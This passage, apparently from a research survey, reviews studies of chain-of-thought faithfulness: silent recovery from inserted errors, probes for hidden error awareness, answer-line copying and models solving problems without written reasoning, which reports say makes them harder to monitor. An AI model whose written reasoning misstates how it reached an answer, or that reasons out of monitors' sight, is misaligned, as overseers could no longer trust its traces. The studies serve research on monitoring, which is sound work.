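Silent recoveries are harder to interpret, and researchers need to know what makes them more or less common. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) divided recoveries into faithful and unfaithful and tested whether the same factors affected both. They sampled 300 correct traces from each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on each of four sets of maths word problems. They then changed a number in each trace, deleted everything after it, and let the model finish.

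Yee and colleagues checked by hand that each wrong number would lead to a wrong answer if the model followed it, and discarded the edits that failed. Three students then labelled the responses. The researchers had tried to automate the labelling with a language model but couldn't get accurate results.

Their definition of faithfulness differs from the usual one. They call reasoning faithful if the text gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion, whether or not it describes what happened inside the model. The annotators labelled a recovery faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation, or wrote the right value straight after the wrong one. They labelled it unfaithful if the right value appeared with no visible source or after incoherent text.

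A continuation such as "3 x 4 = 12. 12 + 5 = 17", written straight after the false step, is therefore faithful by their criteria, although it is silent in the sense used here. Their faithful recoveries include both silent and explicit ones, and their unfaithful recoveries are all silent, so the rate of faithful recovery is only an upper limit on the rate of explicit correction.

### Larger errors and noisier text

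In the first experiment, Yee and colleagues added either 1 or 101 to the same number. These are the results on GSM8K:

| Model | Amount added | Faithful recovery | Unfaithful recovery | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 50.7% | 28.4% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 81.1% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 2.7% | 65.0% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 1.8% | 87.9% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 2.6% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
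| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 7.0% | 72.3% | 20.7% |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error. GPT-4 made more faithful recoveries and fewer unfaithful ones. Claude's additional recoveries were all unfaithful, as were most of Llama's.

These results count against the claim that a silent recovery shows the text wasn't causing the answer. If Claude had recovered silently because it never used the number in the trace, the size of that number would have made no difference. But when the error grew from 1 to 101, Claude's recovery rate rose by 22 percentage points with no increase in faithful recoveries. So in at least 22% of the traces, the wrong number affected whether Claude recovered, even though Claude didn't acknowledge the error in the text. In the remaining silent recoveries, Claude could have either ignored the trace or caught the error without saying so, because it would recover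 from both sizes of error in either case.

In the second experiment, Yee and colleagues kept the wrong number but replaced ten random non-digit characters in the text before it, on the theory that a model would assign a higher probability to mistakes in messy text. Claude's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 98.6%, and the increase again came entirely from unfaithful recoveries. The typing errors gave the model no information about the correct number, yet they raised the recovery rate by 29 points, which makes the rate hard to interpret as a measure of how much the model relies on its reasoning.

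Yee and colleagues also added "being careful to notice and fix any mistakes" to the prompt. This raised Claude's faithful recoveries on GSM8K from 3.2% to 15.9% and lowered its unfaithful recoveries from 66.4% to 60.9%. Some of the difference between silent and open recovery may therefore come from what a model tends to report.

### Whether silent and open recovery have separate mechanisms

Yee and colleagues borrow their argument from psychology and neuroscience, where researchers look for dissociations between abilities. If a brain injury damages one kind of memory and spares another, the two probably depend on at least partly different systems. Similarly, if one change to a trace makes faithful recoveries more common and unfaithful ones less common, a single process that varies only in how well it works can't easily explain both effects.

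The clearest case comes from the third experiment, which varied the position of the error and used only GPT-4. A copying error changes a number already given in the question or an earlier step, as in "each box holds 6 pens". A calculation error changes a newly calculated value, as in "3 x 4 = 14". A propagated error changes both the calculated value and its next appearance, so the 14 seems consistent with its later use.

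| Dataset | Faithful: copying | Faithful: calculation | Faithful: propagated | Unfaithful: copying | Unfaithful: calculation | Unfaithful: propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 72.5% | 68.4% | 25.4% | 26.8% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| ASDiv | 66.8% | 51.3% | 16.3% | 30.7% | 23.0% | 36.5% |
| SVAMP | 67.6% | 55.1% | 13.6% | 30.2% | 21.4% | 40.9% |
| GSM8K | 58.1% | 51.8% | 12.8% | 36.9% | 26.8% | 13.6% |

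Faithful recovery collapsed on every dataset when the error appeared twice. Unfaithful recovery rose on two of them.

A single mechanism can still produce some of these patterns. Suppose a conflict between the trace and the correct value produces a signal in the model that varies in strength. If the signal is weak, the model accepts the error. If it is moderate, the model uses the right value without comment, and if it is strong, the model also writes out the correction. Adding 101 instead of 1 to a value in the trace would then strengthen the signal and move many of GPT-4's recoveries from silent to open, as Yee and colleagues found.

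The results on ASDiv and SVAMP are hard to explain with this simpler account. It predicts that as the signal weakens from copying errors to propagated ones, silent recoveries should first become more common, as open recoveries turn silent, and then less common, as the model recovers less often overall. On these two datasets, silent recoveries instead fell and then rose. That favours at least two routes to the correct value, though the samples have only 200 to 275 traces each. Yee and colleagues go further, concluding that models have "two distinct modes of reasoning", one of which produces text for humans to follow. Their data don't establish that, because a model could have two sources for a number without having two ways of reasoning.

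### Recovery after the thinking section

Reasoning models also recover silently. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a solution to each GSM8K problem, ending it with an arithmetic error. The researchers put this text at the start of an R1-Distill model's thinking section and let the model finish thinking and answer. The R1-Distill models recovered silently on 55% to 78% of the problems.

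In the main example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text gives 3 + 4 as 6, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B carries the error through its thinking, getting 10 eggs left to sell and a total of $20. In its final answer, the model starts again, writes 3 + 4 = 7, and reaches $18 without mentioning the $20.

The calculation that leads to $18 is written out in full, although the researchers call this hidden self-correction. Only the reason the model wrote 7 the second time is hidden. It may have detected the error in its thinking, or it may have solved an easy problem twice and got it right the second time without noticing the error.

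The researchers considered two ways in which the models could have avoided using the corrupted trace. The first was memory, since GSM8K is public and the models may have seen its answers in training. To test this, GPT-5 rewrote the problems with new names, numbers and settings but kept the same solution steps. The second was that the models ignored the trace and solved the problem again from the question. To test this, the researchers hid the question, so that the model had to answer from the corrupted thinking alone. The table gives the share of problems on which the thinking ended wrong and the final answer was right:

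| Model | Original problems | Rewritten problems | Question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 48.7% | 12.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 68.5% | 41.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 77.4% | 71.2% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.0% | 71.6% | 66.8% |

Recovery on the rewritten problems was about as common as on the originals, or more common, so memorised answers can't explain it.

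The results with the question hidden matter more for faithfulness. In the example, the trace still states that Janet eats 3 eggs and uses 4, and that 16 − 6 = 10 are left. The model took the 16, the 3 and the 4 from these lines, rejected the 6, and calculated $18. The trace was the only place in the prompt where the model could find these numbers, but someone who checked only the answer would conclude that the trace had no influence. A silent recovery can therefore occur even when the model depends completely on the rest of the trace.

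The researchers hid the question only on the original problems, so a model that recognised a problem from the trace, such as the one about Janet's ducks, could have recalled the question or its answer. Hiding the question on the rewritten problems would rule this out. The lower recovery rates with the question hidden also suggest that models went back to the question for what they needed in some of the ordinary runs.

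Adding the word "Wait" after the inserted error cut R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's rate of silent recovery from 74.0% to 30.3%. The researchers attribute the drop to models fixing the error openly in their thinking instead. If so, a small prompt would have turned many silent recoveries into explicit corrections, which is another reason to doubt that the two are entirely separate.

### The critique vector

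To find out what happens inside a model during these recoveries, the researchers compared its activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) in two kinds of run. In the first, the thinking and the answer were both correct. In the second, an inserted error had corrupted the thinking, but the answer was still correct. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the final answer and subtracted the first average from the second. They call the difference, calculated over 1,000 training questions, the critique vector.

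The words that the vector made most likely included "Wait", "however" and "but" for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B.

The researchers then steered the models by adding the vector to one layer's activations, or subtracting it, as the models wrote. On GSM8K problems with inserted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% when they added the vector and fell to just over 50% when they subtracted it. Adding it also made all four models better at judging solutions written by others, by about two percentage points on average.

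So the vector affects recovery, but it may not represent the detection of an error. The two kinds of run differ in everything that goes with a corrupted trace, including whether the answer contradicts the thinking. A general tendency to contradict earlier text would produce similar results, and adding the vector sometimes led Qwen3-4B to reject correct solutions.

As a check, the researchers trained a classifier on the same two kinds of run and applied it to runs in which the model had failed to recover. It labelled 64% to 68% of these failures as recoveries. The researchers consider this close to the 50% expected from guessing, but it suggests that the classifier was partly detecting the corruption itself. In a second check, all the runs had corrupted traces, and a new classifier distinguished recovered runs from unrecovered ones fairly well. But it used activations from the final answer,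 when the model was already writing either the right solution or the wrong one.

Steering also doesn't show whether the trace was faithful. A stronger tendency to object would help a model recover whether it relies on its trace and catches a bad step or solves the problem again from the question.

### Whether a silent correction is unfaithful

A silent correction leaves a false statement in the trace, even if the model read the error and depended on the rest of the trace. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that this is enough to make the trace unfaithful. In their example, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5 and 12. It wrongly gives the hypotenuse as 16, later writes that it will add "the hypotenuse length of 13", and then gets the correct perimeter, 30.

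Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful trace, and say that a silent correction violates three of them:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step should matter to the conclusion. Here the 16 could have been almost any number without changing the answer.
- **Completeness.** The trace should disclose every critical cause of the answer. This one omits whatever produced the 13.
- **Soundness.** The steps should follow the standards of good reasoning. A reader who followed these steps would get 5 + 12 + 16 = 33.

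The remaining condition is causal dependence, which requires the conclusion to depend on the reasoning. Barez and colleagues concede that a silent correction may satisfy it, because the step that calculates the hypotenuse can still be "scaffolding for the conclusion" even with the wrong number in it. This is a large concession for anyone using edit tests, which are meant to measure dependence. By this account, a silent recovery is evidence that the trace is inaccurate, but it doesn't settle whether the trace influenced the conclusion.

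The best reply to the argument is that one bad line doesn't make the whole trace a false account. The model in the example did use the Pythagorean theorem and add three sides, as its trace describes. Barez and colleagues allow a faithful trace to leave out much of the model's computation, as long as it works as a simplified causal model of that computation. They also say soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, but they then list it among the jointly necessary conditions. Without soundness, the case against the trace rests on one irrelevant number and one missing calculation, both of which a reader can spot without access to the model.

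Barez and colleagues also discuss the view that on hard tasks the written steps are part of the computation and therefore help cause the answer. They accept that this may be true of some tasks, but warn that a model could alternate between using its written steps and writing steps that don't affect the answer. They therefore recommend testing faithfulness task by task.

The reply is even stronger for edited traces. In the triangle example, the model wrote the 16 itself, so its account of its reasoning was false at that point. If an experimenter instead inserts "3 x 4 = 14" and the model continues with "Then add the 5 loose pens, which makes 17", the text misrepresents how the model got 17, but the experimenter wrote the only false statement. The model left out its correction. That is a reason to worry about whether it would disclose corrections of its own mistakes, but it's weak evidence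 that its unedited traces contain false steps.

The argument does hold for single steps. When a model silently corrects an error, the text gives one value at that step and the model appears to have used another, so the trace is unfaithful there. Someone who reads traces to find out which numbers a model relied on would be misled. Recovery still leaves open whether the trace as a whole is faithful.

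### Detecting an error without correcting it

A silent recovery would be easier to interpret if researchers could tell whether the model had detected the error. They can look for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Researchers often measure a probe's performance by its AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen case with an error than to a randomly chosen case without one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

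In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested probes on arithmetic problems with two to four stages. They replaced the model's answer at one stage with a wrong one and recorded the model's activations before it wrote the next stage. In five model set-ups, the probes distinguished corrupted from clean problems with an AUROC above 0.98. The probes still scored above 0.91 on kinds of error absent from their training data, so they hadn't just learned what particular errors look like.

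The same probes couldn't predict whether the error would spoil the final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). The signal was about equally strong whether or not the model recovered. The text gave almost no sign of it, since the four models running without extended thinking never expressed doubt in 258 traces each. However, these models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and the errors lowered their accuracy by just 4 to 8 percentage points, so the probes had few spoiled answers to predict.

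These results seem to conflict with those of *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, where a classifier did separate recoveries from failures. The difference is probably due to timing, since Goel and colleagues measured activations before the model responded to the error, while the classifier used activations from the final answer. An early signal that something is wrong may be present in nearly every case, and the outcome may depend on what the model does afterwards.

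Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied errors that models made on their own. Their probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.95 whether a trace by Qwen2.5-3B would end in a wrong answer. When asked, the model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones. A probe on the first step alone scored 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that read only the words of that step.

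Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to fix the errors, with little success:

| Method | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Subtracted the error signal as the model wrote | At most 4 points more accurate |
| Selection | Generated up to 12 traces and kept the one with the lowest error score | About as good as a random choice, and worse than a majority vote |
| Retry | Asked the model to revise its answer | 3 points less accurate |
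| Perfectly targeted retry | Asked for a revision only when the answer really was wrong | 1 point more accurate |
| Patching | Blended in activations from a correct trace | Accuracy fell to 0% in the worst case |

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", like a thermometer that can measure a fever but not cure it.

"Error awareness" may be too strong a name for the signal. A probe that predicts failure from the first step, before the trace contains a mistake, can't be detecting that mistake and may mostly be detecting that the problem is hard. Yuan and colleagues compared correct and wrong traces on the same problem, and the wrong ones got higher error scores for most models. They found no such difference for the reasoning model they tested, though they had only 14 suitable problems. The probe was also of little use for choosing among 12 attempts at one problem, where difficulty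 is held constant, which also suggests that it mostly detects difficulty.

A probe that fires on a false step doesn't show that a later recovery was a correction, because the model could have detected the error and still reached the right answer by going back to the question. A probe that fires in an uptake case, where the model uses the false number, doesn't make the trace unfaithful either, because a model can detect an error internally and still build on it.

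### Planted errors and the model's own

All the recovery rates from edit tests describe errors that someone else put into the trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* also reports results for unedited traces, where the thinking section reached a wrong conclusion and the final answer was still right in under 2% of cases. This figure overstates the contrast with the 55% to 78% recovery rates for inserted errors, because most unedited traces had no error to recover from. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's thinking ended wrong on 17.5% of the GSM8K problems, and the model recovered on 1.9% of all the problems, so it recovered from about 11% of its wrong conclusions. For the two larger R1-Distill models, the rates were about 7% and 9%.

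The gap is still wide, but it has two possible causes. Models may be worse at catching their own errors than planted ones. The gap may also arise because models make their own errors mainly on problems they find hard, whereas the researchers planted errors in every problem, including the large majority that the models could solve.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that the source of the error matters in itself. They trained small models on four-digit multiplication and simple Sudoku puzzles. Some of the training solutions contained a planted error followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. To test a model, they cut a solution just after its first error and checked whether the model announced a mistake in the next line.

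On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of the natural errors made by a version of itself trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the planted ones. It often announced a mistake and then wrote the same wrong result.

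The planted errors were realistic. For multiplication, the program that generated them could reproduce at least 95% of the models' own errors exactly. The gap probably arises because a model's own errors occur where its calculation is unreliable, so repeating the calculation gives the same wrong result. A planted error can occur anywhere, but is usually where the model would have been right. The models studied had at most about 1.5 billion parameters and had practised on planted errors, so the gap could be smaller in larger models without that training.

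A model that fails to recover from an error may still be able to correct it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response and compared how often the model reached the right answer. The blind spot is 1 minus the ratio of the second rate to the first. If a model succeeds 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when it is the model's own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. A recovery rate therefore depends on a model's readiness to question its own text as well as on its competence, so a low rate isn't necessarily a sign that the model relies on the trace.

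To test natural errors, Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The sample excluded errors the models had already fixed, so these rates don't measure how often models repair their own work. They do suggest that models can't recognize most of their uncorrected errors even when the errors are presented as someone else's.

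A model can still answer correctly after making an error of its own. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that judges each step of a model's reasoning about a supplied text, found that 49.5% of traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. In one example, the model replaced information from the text with prior knowledge that happened to agree with the correct answer. In another, it partly identified the problem in a later step and adjusted its conclusion. The 49.5% rate is much higher than the 7% to 11% for traces whose thinking ended in a wrong conclusion, partly because *GRACE* counts any faulty step, including those that the model repairs or never uses.

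Planted errors also represent only some of the ways reasoning goes wrong. Yee and colleagues examined 74 faulty traces that GPT-4 had written on its own. Seven contained a calculation error that carried through to later steps, like the errors the researchers had planted. Another six tried to skip steps in a way that resembled the unfaithful recoveries.

A fairer comparison would use problems that a model solves only some of the time. The experimenter could cut off one of its wrong attempts just after the first mistake, plant a mistake of similar size at the same point in one of its correct attempts, and compare how often the model recovers from each. Because both mistakes would occur in the same problem, any remaining difference would have to come from the mistakes themselves or the text around them.

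## Ruling out recovery from the question or the remaining text

A model that answers 17 after an edit has to get the 17 from somewhere. Suppose the pen problem is multiple choice, and an experimenter changes "3 x 4 = 12" to "3 x 4 = 14" but leaves the rest of a finished trace in place. The model could then recover the answer from four places:

| Source of the answer | In the pen problem | Check |
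|---|---|---|
| The question | 3 boxes, 4 pens in each, 5 loose pens | Ask for the answer with no trace |
| Earlier steps | An opening guess such as "probably 17" | Cut the trace just before the edit and ask for the answer |
| Later steps | "12 + 5 = 17. Answer: 17." | Remove the text after the edit, or at least every statement of the answer |
| The answer options | 17 is an option and 19 isn't | Show the options without the question |

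The success rate on the check with no trace is the model's question-only accuracy. Experimenters have to run all of these checks on the model they are testing, because models differ greatly in how well they can answer with so little information.

### Answer options

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave models the options without the question, and every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Models did much better on ARC with the question, so the options can't explain most of their success there. But on the graduate-level questions of SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku and Command-R did almost as well without the question as with it when they answered without reasoning. An experimenter who picks very hard questions to make the trace necessary may therefore pick ones where much of a model's success comes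 from the options.

Screening the questions with a model other than the one under test isn't enough. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested 400 legal questions that had already passed such a screen. From the options alone, GPT-5.6 got 52.4% right, while DeepSeek-R1 got 23.1%, which is no better than chance. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, takes a majority vote of three strong models because any one model's results are noisy. That makes sense for repairing a benchmark, but in an edit test only the model under test matters. The simplest solution is to remove the options and ask for an open answer, which also stops a model from using an inserted number and then picking the nearest option.

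### Earlier steps

Models often settle on an answer long before the trace ends. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured how likely reasoning models were to give each answer after every step. The models typically went from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step, and later steps didn't change the probability of that answer. Stopping at that point shortened the traces by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy. An edit after that point will probably not change the answer, even if the same edit would have changed it earlier.

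In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia measured how much the earlier steps of a correct solution reveal about the answer by showing a model progressively more steps and asking for the answer each time. The model was right 2% of the time with no steps, 27% with two, 53% with three and 77% with four. If the fifth step were edited, the model could therefore recover about three quarters of the answers from the first four.

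A trace may also state its answer near the beginning, so deleting the last line won't necessarily remove it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found the correct answer in the first fifth of about 36% of MATH-500 traces from models trained on ordinary reasoning, and of 45% to 49% of traces from models trained on reasoning whose writer had seen the answer. Some of these matches could be coincidences, since an answer such as 2 can easily appear in the working for another reason.

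*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) describes how to find where a trace first reveals its answer. For AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, a program searches for the correct number standing alone. For exam questions and logic puzzles, a language model looks for the complete answer in one continuous statement. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem or combine partial answers from different places. For the logic puzzles, another pass records which grid cells the trace has filled in correctly so far, because a half-finished grid may be enough to work out the rest. An experimenter can then put the edit before the answer first appears.

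### The answer line

Later steps are the biggest problem when the model doesn't rewrite them. Garcia gave models a question with a completed solution and asked only for the final answer. The solutions came from GSM8K and ended with a line such as "The answer is 17." Garcia corrupted the beginning, middle or end of each solution, then repeated the test with the answer line removed. These are the results for Qwen 2.5-3B, which got only 6% right from the question alone:

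| Solution | Not corrupted | Beginning corrupted | Middle corrupted | End corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer line (100 problems) | 97% | 98% | 97% | 21% |
| Without the answer line (300 problems) | 96% | 94% | 90% | 92% |

Corrupting the end caused a drop of 76 percentage points with the answer line and 4 without it, a 19-fold difference. The confidence interval for the smaller drop runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the difference is large anywhere in that range. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that the model relied on its last step and ignored everything before it.

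For the second row, Garcia replaced the answer line with a sentence that had no number, and reports that corrupting the end sometimes raised accuracy by removing that sentence. The corruption therefore seems to have hit the replacement sentence and left the last calculation intact. If so, the experiment shows that the answer line caused the 76-point drop, but not that the model could do without the last calculation.

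The replacement sentence also caused errors. After "Let me verify this computation", Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. With a plainer sentence, its accuracy on uncorrupted solutions was still only 27%, compared with 61% when the answer line was present.

Another experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, using 300 problems for each combination. This is how often Qwen 2.5-3B gave the correct answer:

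| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Garcia concludes that the reasoning matters far less than the answer line, citing differences of 1 to 5 points between correct and corrupted reasoning in the two models tested. But those solutions all had a correct answer line. When the answer line was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy from 2% to 40%, so the model must have used the steps fairly often.

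The answer line can mislead an experimenter about whether a model uses its reasoning. If the pen trace says "3 x 4 = 14" but still ends "Answer: 17", a model that copies the last line will answer 17, and the multiplication will look irrelevant. If the experimenter changes only the last line, to "Answer: 19", the same model, still copying, will answer 19, and the last step will look essential.

Garcia also checked several other explanations for the copying. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong answer line 69% of the time at the end of its own solutions and 63% at the end of supplied ones, so unfamiliar text wasn't the cause. It also followed wrong lines on common-sense questions, where the answers were words. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 59% of the time when it came last, but only 2% when it appeared in a header before the question. A version of the 7B model without instruction tuning followed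 the wrong line 90% of the time, so that training didn't create the behavior either.

### How copying changes with model size

On the same 100 problems, when the reasoning was correct but the answer line was wrong, the 7B version of Qwen 2.5 gave the answer on that line 59% of the time, the 14B version 6%, and the 32B version 1%. The 32B model gave the correct answer 94% of the time, almost as often as when the answer line was correct.

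Since the 32B model could answer 30 of the 100 problems from the question alone, it might have ignored both the reasoning and the wrong line. Garcia therefore looked at the other 70 separately. The model was still right on 93% of them, so it was getting those answers from the steps.

The effect of the answer line on corruption tests also fades by 32B. With the line removed, the 32B model got every problem right, and corrupting any one part of the solution lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Such small drops don't show which steps the model used, because it could apparently reconstruct any of them from the others.

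The trend is clearer in some model families than in others. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed the wrong line 30% of the time. Qwen3-14B did so 48% of the time, though on a version of the test with a more forceful wrong line. The evidence that copying nearly disappears at 32 billion parameters comes from one model and 100 problems, and Garcia didn't test any larger models.

### Garcia's three requirements

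Garcia recommends a question-only control, a description of where the answer appears, and corruption at every position.

The question-only control requires a model to do significantly better with the trace than without it. This excludes questions that the model can answer without the trace. Garcia had to abandon an early set of arithmetic comparisons because the model could do this. The control would also have raised doubts about Basu and Chakraborty's test on film reviews, which DeepSeek-V3.2 classified about as well without reasoning.

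Statistical significance is a poor threshold for this because it depends on the number of questions. On a set of 60 harder problems, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 18% with the trace and 8% without it. That gap wasn't significant, but it probably would be with 300 problems. A model that scored 97% with the trace and 60% without it would pass easily, even though it could recompute most of the answers. It's better to screen each question and keep those that the model can't answer without the trace.

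Describing the answer format would have revealed the problem with interpreting the 76-point drop. If every solution ends with its answer, a large effect from corrupting the end may come from the answer line, and the experimenter should repeat the test with that line removed. If the most sensitive position then changes, the original result reflected where the answer appeared.

Corrupting every position shows whether a conclusion depends on which part of the trace was corrupted. When the GSM8K solutions included an answer line, a study that corrupted only the middle would have found that Qwen 2.5-3B didn't need its trace at all, while a study that corrupted only the end would have found that it could hardly do without it. The pattern differed in the harder problem set, where the solutions defined their values at the start and never restated the answer. Phi-3-mini's accuracy there fell from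 80% to 3% when Garcia corrupted the beginning, but only to 72% for the middle and 70% for the end.

### When the model writes a new continuation

Garcia presents these results as a re-analysis of Lanham and colleagues' procedure, but that procedure left no old answer line for the model to copy. Lanham and colleagues deleted everything after an inserted mistake and had the model write the rest. Garcia's rates of copying, and their decline with model size, therefore don't apply to that test or to the similar ones by Jia and Mu and by von Recum and colleagues. A leftover answer line also can't explain why an edit did or didn't change the answer in those tests, unless the text before the edit already stated the answer.

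The finding that models mostly copy the last line is also weak evidence of how they use their steps while still working towards the answer, as Garcia's models were.

Reasoning models are a partial exception because they finish a thinking section before they write the answer. The conclusion of that section works much like an answer line, so an experimenter who edits a step in the thinking and leaves the rest in place has the same problem as Garcia.

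The question-only control also applies when a model continues an edited trace, but it rules out less there, because the model can also solve the problem again in writing. Low question-only accuracy shows only that the model can't work out the answer from the question without writing out its reasoning. To find out whether the model solved the problem again in writing, an experimenter has to read the continuation or, as *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* did, hide the question.

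### How hard a question has to be

Korbak and colleagues argue that a long enough chain of serial steps has to pass through the written text. The amount that a strong model can do before it needs to write has grown quickly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 sets of tasks without a chain of thought (CoT). The prompt told the model to give its answer as the very first token, and the researchers confirmed that it used essentially no hidden reasoning tokens. These are some of its scores, with those of the earlier GPT-5.5:

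| Task, with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM1K) | 84% | 97% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Very hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Chains of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Logic puzzles (Puzzle Baron) | 3% | 35% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra's prompt differed from GPT-5.5's and was chosen to discourage reasoning, so it may account for some of the gain. Even so, school maths is now nearly useless for testing whether a model like Astra needs its trace. GPQA, which Xiong and colleagues used for their inserted steps, isn't much better. The look-up result is striking because those tasks are designed to be serial, yet Astra made no errors on chains of up to ten.

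School maths problems can still be suitable for testing other models. Qwen 2.5-3B correctly answered 6% of Garcia's GSM8K problems from the question alone, and Kimi-K2.5, a far larger model, correctly answered 2% of Basu and Chakraborty's school maths problems when it had to answer immediately.

Researchers often summarise such results as a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model gets right half the time. The researchers estimated that Astra's horizon without written reasoning was probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the task sets. A curve fitted to the short-answer tasks alone gave 2.5 hours, but the result fell to 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all.

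The UK government's AI Security Institute reports a similar jump in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes.

Astra doesn't necessarily need a trace for a 40-minute problem, because a model still succeeds half the time at its time horizon. An edit test needs questions that the model almost never gets right without one. On the 19-minute curve, Astra succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 1.5 minutes, roughly a twelfth of 19. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so success falls to 20% only at about twelve times 19 minutes, or nearly four hours. That part of the curve depends heavily on the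 imaginary tasks, so it isn't a reliable way to choose questions.

The kind of task is a better guide. Astra's horizon was 15 to 32 seconds for KenKen and 15 to 24 minutes for competition maths, depending on how the researchers calculated it. A puzzle that takes a person less than a minute can therefore be a better test than a maths problem that takes much longer. Grid puzzles probably require the model to keep track of many entries that constrain one another, which is hard to do without writing them down.

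A trace gives the model extra tokens as well as content, so experimenters should also add filler tokens to the question-only test. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from filler, but counting to 500 raised Astra's score on competition maths from 77% to 89%. Counting to 10, however, lowered its score on a test of numerical scheming by 14 points. The safest estimate of what a model can do without its trace is the best score from several lengths of filler, including none.

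These measurements need repeating for every new model, because a new model may not need a trace for questions that earlier models required one to answer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also help.

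To screen individual questions, an experimenter can ask each one several times without a trace and discard any that the model ever gets right. Repeated attempts are needed because a question that the model answers correctly 30% of the time has a 70% chance of being kept after one attempt, but only about a 3% chance after ten. Astra's answers barely varied between runs, so for a model like that the experimenter would have to vary the prompt or the filler instead. The screen works only with open answers, because a model that guesses at random among four options will get at least one of ten attempts right 94% of the time, and the experimenter would discard nearly all the questions that should be kept.

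The model's answers to the hard questions that remain will tend to be unstable even without an edit, so the sham edits have to use the same questions. An easier set would give a background rate that is too low.

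## Replacing foreign edits with text the model could have written

An edit can cause the recovery that the experimenter is trying to interpret. A model that can multiply 3 by 4 would almost never write "3 x 4 = 14" on its own. If an experimenter inserts that step, the model may check it when it wouldn't check an ordinary step. In that case, the test measures how the model reacts to a strange step rather than how it uses a normal one.

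Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text given everything before it, and off-policy if not. (In reinforcement learning, a model's policy is its probabilities for what to do next.) They argue that off-policy edits trigger error correction, so tests that use them understate the reasoning's influence. They instead replace a sentence with others sampled from the model itself.

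### What makes text foreign to a model

A language model works only from the text so far, so it has no separate record of which words it wrote. Its probabilities for the continuation are the same whether an experimenter typed "3 x 4 = 14" or the model sampled those tokens after the same words. An edit is therefore foreign because it is improbable in its context, and a sentence that is on-policy in one trace can be off-policy in another.

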